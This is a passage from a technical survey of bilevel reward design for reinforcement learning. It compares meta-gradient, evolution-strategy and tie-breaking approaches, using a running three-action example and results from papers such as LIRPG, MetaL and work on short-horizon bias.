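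Maruan Al-Shedivat and colleagues derived the missing term in 2017. If $u(d)$ is the designer's score for a run $d$ of the final policy and doesn't depend directly on $x$, the full gradient is

$$\frac{dF_K}{dx}=\mathbb{E}\Big[u(d)\Big(Z_K^\top\nabla_\theta\log p(d;\theta_K)+\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}Z_j^\top\nabla_\theta\log p(D_j;\theta_j)\Big)\Big],$$

where $Z_j$ is now the derivative with the batches held fixed. The first term covers the effect of $x$ on the final weights. The sum, which Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, call the sampling correction, gives credit for the data. For example, a reward that makes an agent try a door early in training may matter mainly because of what the agent finds behind it, and only this term captures that.

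The sum starts at $j=1$ because $x$ can't influence the first batch, so a one-step gradient needs no correction. Most multi-step methods need the correction but leave it out because it is so noisy. It multiplies the score of the final policy by a sum over every episode in every batch after the first, so giving the agent more data per step makes the designer's estimate noisier. Saxena and Aggarwal's coin-toss estimator is noisy for the same reason. The standard remedy in reinforcement learning is to subtract an estimate of the expected return, but Vuorio and colleagues point out that this biases the correction if the agent trained its value estimate on those same batches.

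### A reward that the agent learns for itself

LIRPG, short for "learning intrinsic rewards for policy gradient", was the first of these methods to learn a reward for a deep reinforcement learning agent. Sorg and colleagues' 2010 gradient worked for an agent that plans by looking ahead and doesn't learn a policy. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the idea to agents that learn one. The agent trains on the task's reward plus a learned "intrinsic" reward, a number between −1 and 1 that a neural network assigns to each observation and action. The outer objective includes only the task's reward.

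LIRPG differentiates a single learning step. In an ordinary policy-gradient step, each action becomes more likely in proportion to the rewards that follow it, so

$$\frac{d\theta_1}{dx}=\alpha\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\Big(\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{i-t}\nabla_x r_x(s_i,a_i)\Big)^{\!\top}.$$

Multiplying this by the gradient of the task's return raises the intrinsic reward after actions the designer would benefit from reinforcing and lowers it after the others. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the reward.

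Strictly, the outer gradient requires a fresh episode from the updated policy. Zheng and colleagues instead reuse the old episode and reweight its actions by how much more or less likely the new policy makes them. Because the same episode then supplies both factors of the product, the errors in the two factors are correlated and the estimate is biased.

The LIRPG experiments covered 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. Adding the learned reward improved the score on all 15, and by more than 10% (on a scale normalised by human scores) on nine. But the comparison favours LIRPG, because the baseline kept its default settings while the LIRPG results are the best from a search over six weights for the intrinsic reward and four values of another setting. A simpler baseline, which gives the agent a constant reward of 0.01 for every step it stays alive, did better than LIRPG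 on SpaceInvaders and Asterix.

The tests on five simulated robots are cleaner because Zheng and colleagues used the same settings for all five. They gave the agent its accumulated reward only every 20 steps, which makes it hard to work out which actions produced the reward. Over ten runs per robot, the learned reward clearly helped on four robots and hurt on the fifth, a four-legged "Ant". They also trained the policies on the learned reward without the task's reward. This did about as well on three robots, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah, so the learned reward must have contained most of what the agent needed to know about the task. However, the learned reward kept changing during training, and nobody tested whether a new agent could learn from the final version.

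LIRPG optimizes the reward only for its effect on the agent's next update. A follow-up with the same lead author, *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), optimizes the reward for its effect over the agent's whole lifetime of learning and lets it depend on the agent's history. The reward can then encourage exploration whose benefits come much later.

### Weights on a supplied shaping reward

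Hu and colleagues use the same methods for an easier problem, learning the weights on a supplied shaping reward. Their system, BiPaRS, includes three ways of estimating how the policy changes with the weights.

Explicit mapping gives the policy network the current weights as an extra input. The policy's response to the weights is then the derivative of the network's output with respect to that input, which takes little compute. But the network only receives the weights for the current state, so the derivative misses the effect of weights in states the agent reaches later.

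Meta-gradient learning differentiates through one learning step, as LIRPG does. With $N$ samples per batch, $n$ policy weights and $m$ parameters for the shaping weights, the computation is proportional to $N(n+m)$ if the designer multiplies the factors in an order that avoids building the full $n\times m$ matrix.

Incremental meta-gradient learning carries $Z$ through all of training with the recursion above and never resets it. This makes it an untruncated, forward-mode method, though without the sampling correction. Because the weights change after every round, $Z$ describes what would have happened if the designer had shifted every round's weights by the same amount from the start. Hu and colleagues give the computational complexity as $Nn^3$ because of the Hessian term, which they suggest approximating or dropping.

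The hardest tests used a harmful hint in cart-pole, which subtracted 0.1 whenever the agent reduced the pole's tilt. With continuous actions, both meta-gradient methods ended near 180 steps out of a possible 200, close to an agent without the hint, while explicit mapping reached about 130. With discrete actions, the meta-gradient methods did better than the agent without the hint, which levelled off at 170. Agents that added the hint directly to the reward stayed near the bottom throughout. The learned weights were correctly negative, and a new agent that started with them learned faster and reached a better policy than one without any hint. This last result is the most useful for a designer because it shows that the weights didn't only suit one agent at one stage of its training.

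However, Hu and colleagues beat all three methods on this problem with a much simpler one, which replaced the weight function with a single number. The agent learned faster and better with it, whether the hint was helpful or harmful. This makes sense because a hint that is wrong everywhere only needs its sign flipped, which a single number can do. The weight function was worth having only if the hint was made helpful when the pole leaned right and harmful when it leaned left.

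### Tuning how fast a penalty adapts

When the agent has to keep some average cost $C$ below a limit $\beta$, the training algorithm usually adapts the constraint's multiplier, the price $m$ of that cost, and raises it whenever the agent exceeds the limit. How fast the price moves matters a great deal, and MetaL, a method from Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, learns this speed with a one-step meta-gradient. The price follows

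$$m\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;m+\alpha_m e^{\kappa}\,(C-\beta)\big),$$

and the designer's parameter is $\kappa$. The agent trains on its ordinary reward minus $m$ times the cost.

They tested it on four simulated control tasks, with limits that ranged from easy to impossible to satisfy, and averaged everything over eight runs per setting. The overshoot is the average cost above the limit, and the last column subtracts 1,000 times the overshoot from the return:

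| Method | Return | Overshoot | Penalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 928 | 0.49 | 433 |
| Adaptive price, fixed speed | 648 | 0.17 | 479 |
| Fixed price of 0.1 | 907 | 0.27 | 641 |
| Fixed price of 1 | 684 | 0.17 | 512 |
| MetaL | 921 | 0.24 | 678 |

MetaL does best in the last column, but that result depends on the chosen factor of 1,000. With a factor above about 3,400, a fixed penalty weight of 1 would do better. A fixed penalty weight of 0.1 comes close to MetaL on average, although it failed completely on the humanoid robot in one setting where the limit was achievable.

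MetaL's outer objective is the critic's error in predicting the agent's returns, not the penalised return itself. If an outcome is better than the critic predicted while the agent is over the limit, the update increases $\kappa$, so the penalty rises faster and brings the outcome closer to the prediction. Calian and colleagues chose this objective because it worked best of the versions they tried, while the policy's own loss worked worst. They argue that an accurate critic is essential for learning a good policy.

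Their account of what happens when the limit is impossible to meet suggests why MetaL works. If the penalty weight is updated at a fixed speed, it keeps rising while the agent is over the limit, until the agent gives up on the task. In MetaL, $\kappa$ falls, so the factor $e^\kappa$ goes to zero and the weight stops rising at a moderate value. The agent then learns the task properly at that weight. This is a good outcome, but it depends on the weight happening to stop rising early enough. The outer objective doesn't include the designer's view of how much a violation matters.

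### Short-horizon bias

LIRPG, MetaL and the less compute-intensive meta-gradient version of BiPaRS all evaluate a reward by its effect on the agent's next update. The three-action example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the agent starts from a policy that takes the intended action 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, perhaps because it first learned to imitate a person. At $x=0$ and $\tau=0.5$, the gradient through one step of size 1 is +0.029, because a higher penalty lowers the reward for the shortcut and so the agent moves away from the intended action more slowly. After enough steps the agent moves away anyway, and the penalty then affects only how often it ends up at the variant. The slope at convergence is −0.206 wherever the agent starts, so a designer who follows the one-step gradient raises a penalty that they should leave at zero.

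The best-known study of this problem concerns learning rates rather than rewards. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied tuning a neural network's learning rate by differentiating through a limited number of training steps. The tuned rates were far too small. Gradient noise makes the weights jitter in directions where the loss is steep, and a lower learning rate reduces this jitter immediately. It also stalls progress in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but the harm appears only much later.

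A two-dimensional example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the curvatures are 1 and 0.01, the squared distances from the optimum are 0.01 and 100 respectively, and the noise variance is 1 in both directions. The flat direction, with curvature 0.01, accounts for 99% of the loss that training could remove. The learning rate that minimises the loss after one step is 0.02, and at that rate 100 steps cover only 2% of the distance to the optimum in the flat direction. A rate of 0.5 would cover 92% of it in 500 steps. The higher rate would also increase the jitter, but the designer could remove that by lowering the rate at the end.

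Wu and colleagues found the same thing on larger problems. On a noisy quadratic problem with 1,000 dimensions, choosing the best learning rate and momentum for each next step led to a final loss of 63.86, compared with 4.25 for a schedule optimised over all 250 steps. Even a fixed learning rate and momentum did better than this greedy schedule, with a loss of 42.19. They then tuned schedules for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The schedule tuned over 100 steps reduced the learning rate much too quickly, and after 20,000 steps its training loss was more than a thousand times that of the schedule tuned over the full 20,000.

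The bias arises only when there is both noise and a mixture of steep and flat directions. With exact gradients, or with equal curvature in all directions, the greedy choice is optimal. But ignoring the noise when looking ahead doesn't work. Using the same batch of data for every look-ahead step made the tuned rates so large that training was unstable.

In a plain policy-gradient step, doubling every reward has exactly the same effect as doubling the step size. Because policy gradients are noisy and badly conditioned, a designer who tunes a reward over a short horizon may shrink it to steady the agent's updates, which looks like progress but slows learning. Algorithms that normalise their gradients or rewards are less prone to this problem. The mistaken penalty above has a different cause, since it arises even with exact gradients.

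### Longer horizons and noisier estimates

Looking further ahead reduces the bias but adds noise. Bonnet, Caron and colleagues (2021), in *One Step at a Time*, measured both on the game Snake, played on a 12 × 12 board with a maximum score of 143. The meta-gradient tuned four settings of the learning algorithm, including the discount factor. For each update of these settings, they let the agent take several trial steps, differentiated through all of them, and then kept only the first. The agent's own training was therefore the same apart from the settings. These are averages over three runs, with the spread of the meta-gradient relative to the one-step version:

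| Steps differentiated | Final score | Standard deviation of the meta-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed settings) | 67 | – |
| 1 | 85 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 | 23.5 |
| Mixture of 1 to 3 | 115 | 1.7 |
| Mixture of 1 to 5 | 113 | 2.6 |

Looking ahead ten steps works no better than looking ahead one. Noise seems to be the cause, because longer horizons did give faster learning on a much simpler prediction problem, where Bonnet and colleagues could average 256 estimates for every update. They therefore average the gradients for all horizons up to some maximum, with more weight on the short ones. This removes much of the noise and keeps most of the benefit of looking ahead, but it doesn't save any data, since the agent still has to play out every trial step.

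Vuorio and colleagues separated the effect of the horizon from that of the sampling correction. Their main test was a bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards, and the designer sets one learning rate for early training and one for late training. Without truncation, the corrected gradient found the best pair of rates, while the uncorrected gradient moved away from that pair even when it started nearby. But the variance of the full corrected gradient was several orders of magnitude larger than that of an uncorrected gradient over a single step, partly because the one-step gradient is about ten times too small. With truncation, the correction is biased and sometimes increases the total bias.

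In a small grid world where two objects swapped rewards every 6,400 steps, the designer's performance depended mostly on the length of the horizon. The correction helped with short horizons but made learning very slow with long ones. Vuorio and colleagues concluded that none of the estimators they tried was good enough to train a complex set of parameters, and a reward network's parameters are certainly complex.

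### A dispute about the Hessian

*A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) tested LIRPG itself in a small MDP where the exact gradient could be calculated. The intrinsic reward was a table with one entry per state-action pair. The gradient from ordinary automatic differentiation agreed well with the exact gradient when the agent took one learning step, but the correlation was low after five. An estimator designed to get the Hessian nearly right still had a fairly high correlation after five steps.

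The three-action example shows the cause. Automatic differentiation takes the sampled formula for the policy gradient, reward times $\log\pi(a)$, and differentiates it a second time without accounting for the fact that the probability of sampling $a$ also depends on the weights. For a softmax policy, the second derivative of $\log\pi(a)$ is the same for every action, so on average the method gives minus the mean reward times a fixed matrix. At the uniform policy with $x=0$ and no entropy bonus, this gives a curvature of −0.5 in every direction that changes the policy, while the true curvature lies between −0.096 and +0.096. Adding 10 to every reward would not change the true Hessian, but it would change the automatic curvature to about −3.8. One-step gradients avoid this error because they contain no Hessian.

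Vuorio and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that using an estimate of the true Hessian in a meta-gradient adds bias, and that plain automatic differentiation is correct. The two results apply to different agents. Liu and colleagues compare with an agent that follows the exact policy gradient at every step, while Vuorio and colleagues consider one that follows noisy, sampled gradients, as real agents do. The second agent's update is the sampled formula, so differentiating that formula is correct, and the sampling correction accounts for how the data depend on the weights. Designers usually use automatic differentiation without this correction, which gives the wrong gradient for both agents.

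The estimate of the true Hessian can still help in practice. Liu and colleagues used it on Atari games to tune the discount factor and a related setting over three steps, and scores improved substantially. However, the uncorrected three-step method had done worse than not tuning the settings.

Yunhao Tang defended the usual practice of using a biased gradient estimate in *Biased Gradient Estimate with Drastic Variance Reduction for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021). If the agent uses $N$ samples per learning step, the variance of the unbiased estimator grows in proportion to $N$. Tang shows that a simpler estimator, close to what most people already use, has a variance that shrinks like $1/N$ and a bias that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. With 100 samples and ignoring constants, its variance is 10,000 times smaller than the unbiased estimator's, and its bias is about 0.1. That is a good tradeoff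 for a designer with limited data. The result covers only the bias from sampling, and more samples don't reduce the bias from a horizon that is too short.

Meta-gradients have since worked on a much larger scale. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that they had used them to learn a complete reinforcement learning rule, DiscoRL, from the experience of many agents in many environments. DiscoRL beat human-designed rules on the Atari benchmark. The researchers learned the agent's update rule rather than the reward, but the result shows that the noise is manageable with enough agents and computing power.

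### Outer loops that only look at the result

The designer can avoid all of these derivatives by treating training as a black box, which takes in a reward and gives back a score. Evolution strategies do this by adding random noise to the reward parameters, training an agent for each noisy version, and moving towards the versions that scored well. With noise of size $\sigma$, the estimate is

$$\nabla F_\sigma(x)=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[\epsilon\,F(x+\sigma\epsilon)\big],$$

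the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the hyper-objective. The agent's data change with the reward in every trial run, so the estimate includes the effect of $x$ on the data automatically. Its memory use doesn't grow with the length of training either.

The smoothing can also get the designer off the plateau in the three-action example, where the exact agent's hypergradient is zero. With $\sigma=1$, about one trial in 15 from $x=2$ lands below 0.5, and the smoothed slope at $x=2$ is −0.13, which is enough to move the designer to the good side of the step. With $\sigma=0.1$, practically no trial lands there and the slope vanishes again. So the noise has to be about as wide as the plateau, and the designer doesn't know that width in advance.

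The main drawback is that the number of trial runs grows in proportion to the number of reward parameters. Tuning a penalty or a few weights this way is practical, but tuning a reward network with thousands of weights usually isn't. Vuorio and colleagues found that evolution strategies can be less noisy than the corrected meta-gradient when the agent trains for a long time. In their grid world, though, evolution strategies learned quickly and then drifted away from the good solution they had found.

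DERL (*Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) replaces the random noise with a language model. The language model writes a reward function by combining simple building blocks, an agent trains on it, and the trained agent's score on validation tasks becomes the language model's own reward. Despite the name, no derivative passes through the agent's training. If $q_\phi(x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\phi$ writes the reward $x$, the update follows

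$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_\phi}\big[(F(x)-b)\,\nabla_\phi\log q_\phi(x)\big],$$

where $b$ is again a baseline. Evolution strategies use the same formula with a normal distribution in place of the language model. The advantage of the language model is that its proposals can differ in structure as well as in numbers. In the three-action example, it could add the missing penalty on the variant, if its building blocks allowed one. But the designer pays for every proposal with a training run.

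## Agents with more than one best response

Every method so far assigns each reward a single value of the designer's objective, either by calculating it or by scoring a trained agent. In the three-action example, a penalty of 0.5 makes the shortcut and the unpenalised variant equally good for the agent, so this value is undefined without a rule for how the agent chooses between them.

This single point matters because optimisers tend to converge to points like it. The smallest incentive that changes an agent's behaviour is the one that makes it exactly indifferent between the old behaviour and the new one.

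### Hoping for the best or planning for the worst

Let $\Pi^*(x)$ be the set of best responses to $x$. The two standard conventions are

$$F_{\text{opt}}(x)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi^*(x)}f(x,\pi),\qquad F_{\text{pess}}(x)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi^*(x)}f(x,\pi).$$

The optimistic convention assumes that the agent breaks ties in the designer's favour, and the pessimistic convention assumes that it breaks them against the designer. At $x=0.5$ the optimistic value is 0 and the pessimistic value is −1. The two agree everywhere else, and both jump from 0 to −1 as the penalty passes 0.5.

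The choice of convention can determine whether a best reward exists. Suppose the designer also collects revenue worth $0.1x$ from the penalty. An optimistic designer sets $x=0.5$ and expects 0.05. A pessimistic designer expects −0.95 at $x=0.5$, but any penalty below 0.5 is worse than a slightly higher one that is still below 0.5, so no best penalty exists.

Like the KKT reformulation, any single-level reformulation that chooses the policy together with $x$ is optimistic, because maximising over policies also breaks the agent's ties in the designer's favour. This includes the penalty method without an entropy bonus, since tied policies have the same inner gap and differ only in the designer's objective. In the three-action example, every penalty from 0 to 0.5 scores equally well under these methods, although 0.5 is good only if the agent breaks the tie in the designer's favour.

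*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent on a small grid can walk to a goal worth 3, or to a goal worth 2 by a route through a marked cell. The designer wants the agent to pass through the marked cell and has a budget of 1 to add to the cell's reward. If the designer adds the full amount, both routes are worth 3. The optimistic value is 1, while the pessimistic value is 0 for every reward within the budget. A common informal remedy for ties is to change the reward slightly so that the agent has a strict preference, but here a change that made the agent prefer the marked route would exceed the budget.

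In a second version, with one obstacle removed, each route has an equally good twin, so no reward can make the best response unique. This tie is harmless because the twin routes through the marked cell are worth the same to the designer. The designer only needs to value all the best responses equally, which is a weaker condition than uniqueness.

Wu and colleagues get this by looking for a reward in the interior of a policy's region, the set of rewards to which that policy is a best response. The policy must achieve the optimistic optimum. Their designer earns 1 for each visit to a state that can carry an incentive. At such an interior reward, the agent has no other best response with fewer of these visits. If it had one, lowering all the incentives by a small $\epsilon$ would reduce the first policy's return by more than the second's, and the agent would strictly prefer the second. The original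 reward would then be on the boundary of the first policy's region, not in its interior. An interior solution exists whenever the designer can reach the optimistic optimum without spending the whole budget, and a mixed-integer linear programme finds it.

In the three-action example, the shortcut is a best response for all $x$ up to 0.5. A penalty of 0 has a margin of 0.5, so the agent still takes the shortcut if it misperceives the penalty by less than 0.5. A penalty of 0.5 has no margin. However, the argument depends on the designer's value being tied to the incentives. If a fourth action gives the agent the same reward as the shortcut, $2-x$, but is worth −2 to the designer, every interior penalty leaves a harmful tie that no value of $x$ can break.

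### How badly the hyper-objective can behave

Even with smooth objectives, the hyper-objective can have more than an occasional jump. In *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2025) study problems in which both levels minimise a loss. They prove that essentially any lower semicontinuous function can be the hyper-objective of such a problem with infinitely differentiable losses. A lower semicontinuous function may jump, but its value at a jump is never above the values it approaches from nearby.

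The proof is short. Take any such function $g$ and consider all the points on or above its graph. These points form a closed set, and by a theorem of Hassler Whitney every closed set is exactly where some smooth function is zero. Call that function $h(x,y)$. Let the inner problem minimise $h(x,y)^2$ over $y$, so that its solutions are all $y\ge g(x)$, and let the outer loss be $y$ itself. An optimistic designer gets the smallest of these, $g(x)$. (Two more inner variables deal with places where $g$ is infinite.)

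The designer could therefore have to optimize the Weierstrass function, which is continuous but has no slope anywhere, or the Cantor staircase, which climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. The staircase has infinitely many plateaus like those in the three-action example. No gradient method can be expected to work on either function.

Such an inner problem, indifferent along a whole half-line, looks nothing like an agent, so Bolte and colleagues turn to problems in which both losses are polynomials. The hyper-objective is then semi-algebraic, meaning that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe its graph. This allows steps, absolute values and square roots but rules out the staircase. If the inner variables are unbounded, every semi-algebraic function, even one with jumps, is the hyper-objective of some polynomial problem. If they are confined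 to a box, the possible hyper-objectives are exactly the semi-algebraic functions that are lower semicontinuous and bounded on every bounded region.

Making the inner problem convex hardly helps. Bolte and colleagues replace each product of inner variables with a new variable, which makes the inner loss linear over a convex set, and they still get the same class of functions as for the box. The three-action example is a simple case, since the exact agent solves a linear programme and its hyper-objective is still a step function.

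They also prove that, given two polynomials of degree at most five, with the inner variables in a box, it is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard to decide whether the designer can get the loss below a given number. The class $\Sigma_2^p$, one level above NP, consists of problems of deciding whether there is an $x$ such that *every* $y$ fails some quick test. Most complexity theorists believe that $\Sigma_2^p$-hard problems are strictly harder than anything in NP.

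The proof encodes the problem of deciding, for a given set of whole numbers and an interval, whether the interval contains a whole number that no subset adds up to. With 1, 2 and 5 and the interval from 3 to 4, it does, because no subset adds up to 4. The designer picks the target by setting its binary digits, and the inner problem searches for a subset that adds up to it. The designer succeeds if the search fails. The construction deliberately includes a tie between a response that gives the designer a loss of 1 and one that rewards the designer for the search's failure. Because of this tie, the proof depends on the optimistic convention and doesn't carry over to the pessimistic one. It also doesn't cover convex inner problems.

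The hardness result overstates the difficulty for a tabular agent. If the reward is linear in $x$ and the outer objective doesn't depend on $x$, Buchheim's certificate shows that the decision problem is in NP. The extra level of difficulty arises when the agent's own problem is hard, as it may be when the policy is a neural network, and even then the result describes only the worst case.

These results don't apply to a strongly convex inner problem, because it has a single solution that moves smoothly with $x$. The entropy bonus gives a tabular agent the same property. For continuity alone, a unique best response is enough if the set of policies is closed and bounded, as it is for a table of probabilities. A limit of best responses is then itself a best response, so the agent's policy can't jump if there is only one best response at each $x$. A tabular agent's hyper-objective therefore jumps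 only where there is a tie. The weights of a neural network have no such bounds. In Bolte and colleagues' unbounded constructions, the hyper-objective jumps however ties are broken, because all the inner solutions at a given $x$ give the designer the same value.

### The choice made by a vanishing entropy bonus

In practice, designers rarely choose a rule for ties. The training algorithm supplies one, and it is usually neither optimistic nor pessimistic.

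As the temperature falls to zero, an agent with an entropy bonus settles on the best response with the most entropy, which at the tie in the three-action example is worth −0.5 to the designer. In the theorem of Zeng and colleagues, the entropy in each state counts in proportion to how often the agent visits it:

$$\pi^*(x)=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi^*(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[\text{entropy of }\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big],$$

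where $d^\pi$ is the distribution of discounted visits to states under $\pi$. It isn't obvious that this maximum is unique, because the set of optimal policies is not convex and the weighted entropy is not concave. Their proof relies on the set being connected and having a special structure.

The weighting by visits makes the choice depend on irrelevant details. Suppose the shortcut leads to a second state, where the agent presses one of nine buttons that do nothing and the episode ends. This choice of buttons adds $\gamma\tau\log 9$ to the regularised value of the shortcut. The softmax divides this by $\tau$, so at the tie the shortcut becomes $9^\gamma$ times as likely as the variant, however low the temperature. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the agent takes the shortcut about nine times out of ten, and the designer gets about −0.1 instead of −0.5.

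*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a different rule that computes the values of actions at one temperature and lets the agent act at a higher one. If the higher temperature falls more slowly, the extra $\gamma\tau\log 9$ becomes negligible relative to it, and the limiting policy gives all optimal actions equal probability. The designer would then get −0.5 again, with or without the buttons. The paper also notes that the effect of temperature on the regularised solution is poorly understood outside tabular problems.

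Close to a tie, an agent with a low temperature can also lose very little return while its policy remains far from any optimal one. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) distinguishes the return that the regularised agent gives up from the distance between its policy and the nearest optimal one. At $x=0.49$ and $\tau=0.05$, the agent in the three-action example takes the variant 45% of the time. This lowers the agent's return by only 0.0045 but leaves the designer 0.45 worse off.

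### Slopes at low temperature

The bonus replaces the jump with a smooth slope, which approaches a jump again as the temperature $\tau$ falls. In the three-action example, the slope is $\pi(\text{shortcut})\,[\pi(\text{intended})-\pi(\text{variant})]/\tau$. At the tie and a low temperature, the agent takes the shortcut and the variant half the time each, so the slope is about $-0.25/\tau$. Away from the tie, one of these two probabilities shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls, much faster than $1/\tau$ grows, so the slope goes to zero.

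| Temperature τ | Slope at x = 0 | Slope at x = 0.5 | Slope at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.21 | −0.23 | −0.031 |
| 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.76 | −0.0066 |
| 0.1 | −0.066 | −2.5 | −0.000003 |
| 0.05 | −0.0009 | −5.0 | −2 × 10⁻¹² |

At $\tau=0.05$, nearly all of the drop from 0 to −1 happens within about 0.2 of the tie. At $x=2$, the hypergradient is correct but too small to be useful in practice. It is also impossible to estimate from samples, since the agent takes the shortcut about once in ten trillion actions. Near the tie, the curvature grows like $1/\tau^2$, so a safe step size there must shrink like $\tau^2$, which further slows progress on the plateaus.

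The natural compromise is to start at a high temperature and cool gradually. This works in the example because a lower penalty is better at every temperature, but it can fail if the variant's value to the designer is −0.1 instead of −1. With an exact agent, the designer still gets more from a penalty below 0.5 (0) than from one above it (−0.1). But at $\tau=0.25$ the agent's accidental use of the intended action outweighs the mild harm of the variant, and the slope is positive all the way to $x=3$. The sign reverses once $\tau$ falls below 0.22, but by $\tau=0.2$ the slope at $x=3$ is only about $-3\times10^{-7}$, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. A designer who has followed the correct gradient at every temperature is therefore stuck with a penalty above 0.5.

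The convergence theorem for Zeng and colleagues' falling-temperature method doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only a point with a small hypergradient, and every point on a plateau has one. The theorem also assumes an invertible Hessian, which makes the hyper-objective differentiable, so it doesn't cover problems whose hyper-objective jumps.

### Continuing the agent or starting again

When the agent is a neural network, many settings of the weights can be optimal, and the one that training finds depends on where it starts. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways of running the inner optimization. With a cold start, the designer resets the inner weights to the same initial values after each outer update and retrains. With a warm start, training continues from the current weights, often for only a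 few steps. Warm starts take far less computation and are more common.

In the three-action example, the designer's payoff at the tie depends on how the agent was trained. An exact agent trained at $x=0.4$ takes the shortcut. If the penalty then rises to 0.5, the shortcut is still optimal, so the agent keeps taking it and the designer gets 0. If the penalty instead falls to 0.5 from 0.6, the agent keeps taking the variant and the designer gets −1. A new softmax agent trained at the tie, with equal initial probabilities and no entropy bonus, treats the two actions identically, and the designer gets −0.5.

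An agent whose training continues when the reward changes can also retain the effects of earlier rewards. For a quadratic inner loss, gradient descent converges to the solution closest to its starting point. Suppose an agent has two weights, both initially zero. Any weights with $w_1=1$ are optimal under reward A, any with $w_2=1$ are optimal under reward B, and the designer wants both weights to equal 1. Training on A and then on B leads to (1, 1), so the designer concludes that B is an excellent reward, but a new agent trained only on B ends at (0, 1).

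Vicol and colleagues demonstrate this with dataset distillation, where the outer problem is to find a few artificial examples such that a model trained on them does well on a large original data set. Only the outer objective uses the original data, so one would expect the artificial examples to contain everything the model learns about that data.

In their first test, the two classes formed concentric rings, and the outer parameters were two artificial points, one per class. Two points can't describe a circle, and a network trained from scratch on the final pair separated the rings badly. The network that had kept training as the points moved did nearly as well as one trained on the original data. The points had traced the boundary between the rings, and the network had fitted their whole path, though no single pair along it was sufficient.

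They then distilled sets of labelled images into one or ten artificial examples. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the model was a linear classifier, and an artificial example consisted of an image and ten numbers that spread its label over the digits. The table gives the accuracy on the original data with one and ten artificial examples. Random guessing would give 10%.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
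|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7% / 89.1% | 33.2% / 83.0% | 17.6% / 46.9% |
| Warm start, continued model | 90.8% / 97.5% | 88.2% / 94.2% | 50.3% / 59.8% |
| Warm start, new model trained on the final examples | 12.9% / 17.1% | 7.0% / 12.6% | 10.2% / 8.9% |

The continued model appears best by a wide margin, but the examples that remain afterwards are almost worthless. With a single MNIST example, the cold start quickly settled on a label that mixed three digits. The warm start kept changing the label and so trained the model on all ten digits in turn. The information about the original data went into the model's weights, and the outer parameters kept only what the model was trained on last.

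The effect also appeared when the outer parameters, tuned on validation data, were the weights of a linear network that transforms training images. On MNIST, the continued classifier reached 92.8% accuracy, a cold start 84.9%, and a new classifier trained with the final transformation 9.2%. But Vicol and colleagues mention a 2016 study by Jelena Luketina and colleagues that tuned regularisation strengths during training and found that retraining from scratch gave a better model than continuing.

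These experiments trained classifiers on data, not agents on rewards, so applying their results to reward design is an inference. If the designer tunes a reward while the same agent keeps learning, the agent's good behaviour may come from the whole sequence of rewards, and the final reward may fail to produce it in a new agent. Most of the methods above keep training the same agent, including LIRPG, BARFI, SoBiRL and the method of Zeng and colleagues. The problem does not arise for a tabular agent with a fixed entropy bonus and enough training, because it reaches the same policy from any starting point. It also matters little if the designer intends to deploy the agent trained throughout and discard the reward.

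The closest direct evidence comes from preference learning. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze rewards that had been learned alongside one agent and trained new agents on them. On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, they varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of data collection, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. Training the original agent longer improved its performance but made the new agents worse. In a small two-room world where the agent should stay in one room, some new agents did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing.

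McKinney and colleagues attribute the failures to missing data, not to memory in the agent's weights. A good agent produces mostly good behaviour to compare, so the reward model learns little about the bad behaviour a new agent starts with, and it may assign high rewards to places the original agent never visited. Averaging five reward models removed the failures in the two-room world without noticeably changing the original agent's performance. The results therefore support the inference's conclusion but not its mechanism. However, the shaping weights that Hu and colleagues learned for cart-pole did train a new agent successfully. The only way to find out whether a learned reward can train new agents is to freeze the final reward, train several new agents on it from scratch, and score them with the outer objective.

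Those new agents should probably train for as long as the original did. *Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning* (Ramzi, Ablin and colleagues, 2023) studies outer parameters tuned with a fixed number of inner steps, for linear inner equations and a quadratic outer loss. If there are enough outer parameters, tuning minimizes the training loss after exactly that many steps, so running the inner solver for longer can't reduce the loss and may increase it. In the paper's experiments, extra steps didn't help networks whose output is the solution of an equation, but they did help models that had to adapt to many different tasks. A reward network with thousands of weights, tuned for a single task, seems closer to the first case.

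## When an imperfectly trained agent misleads the designer

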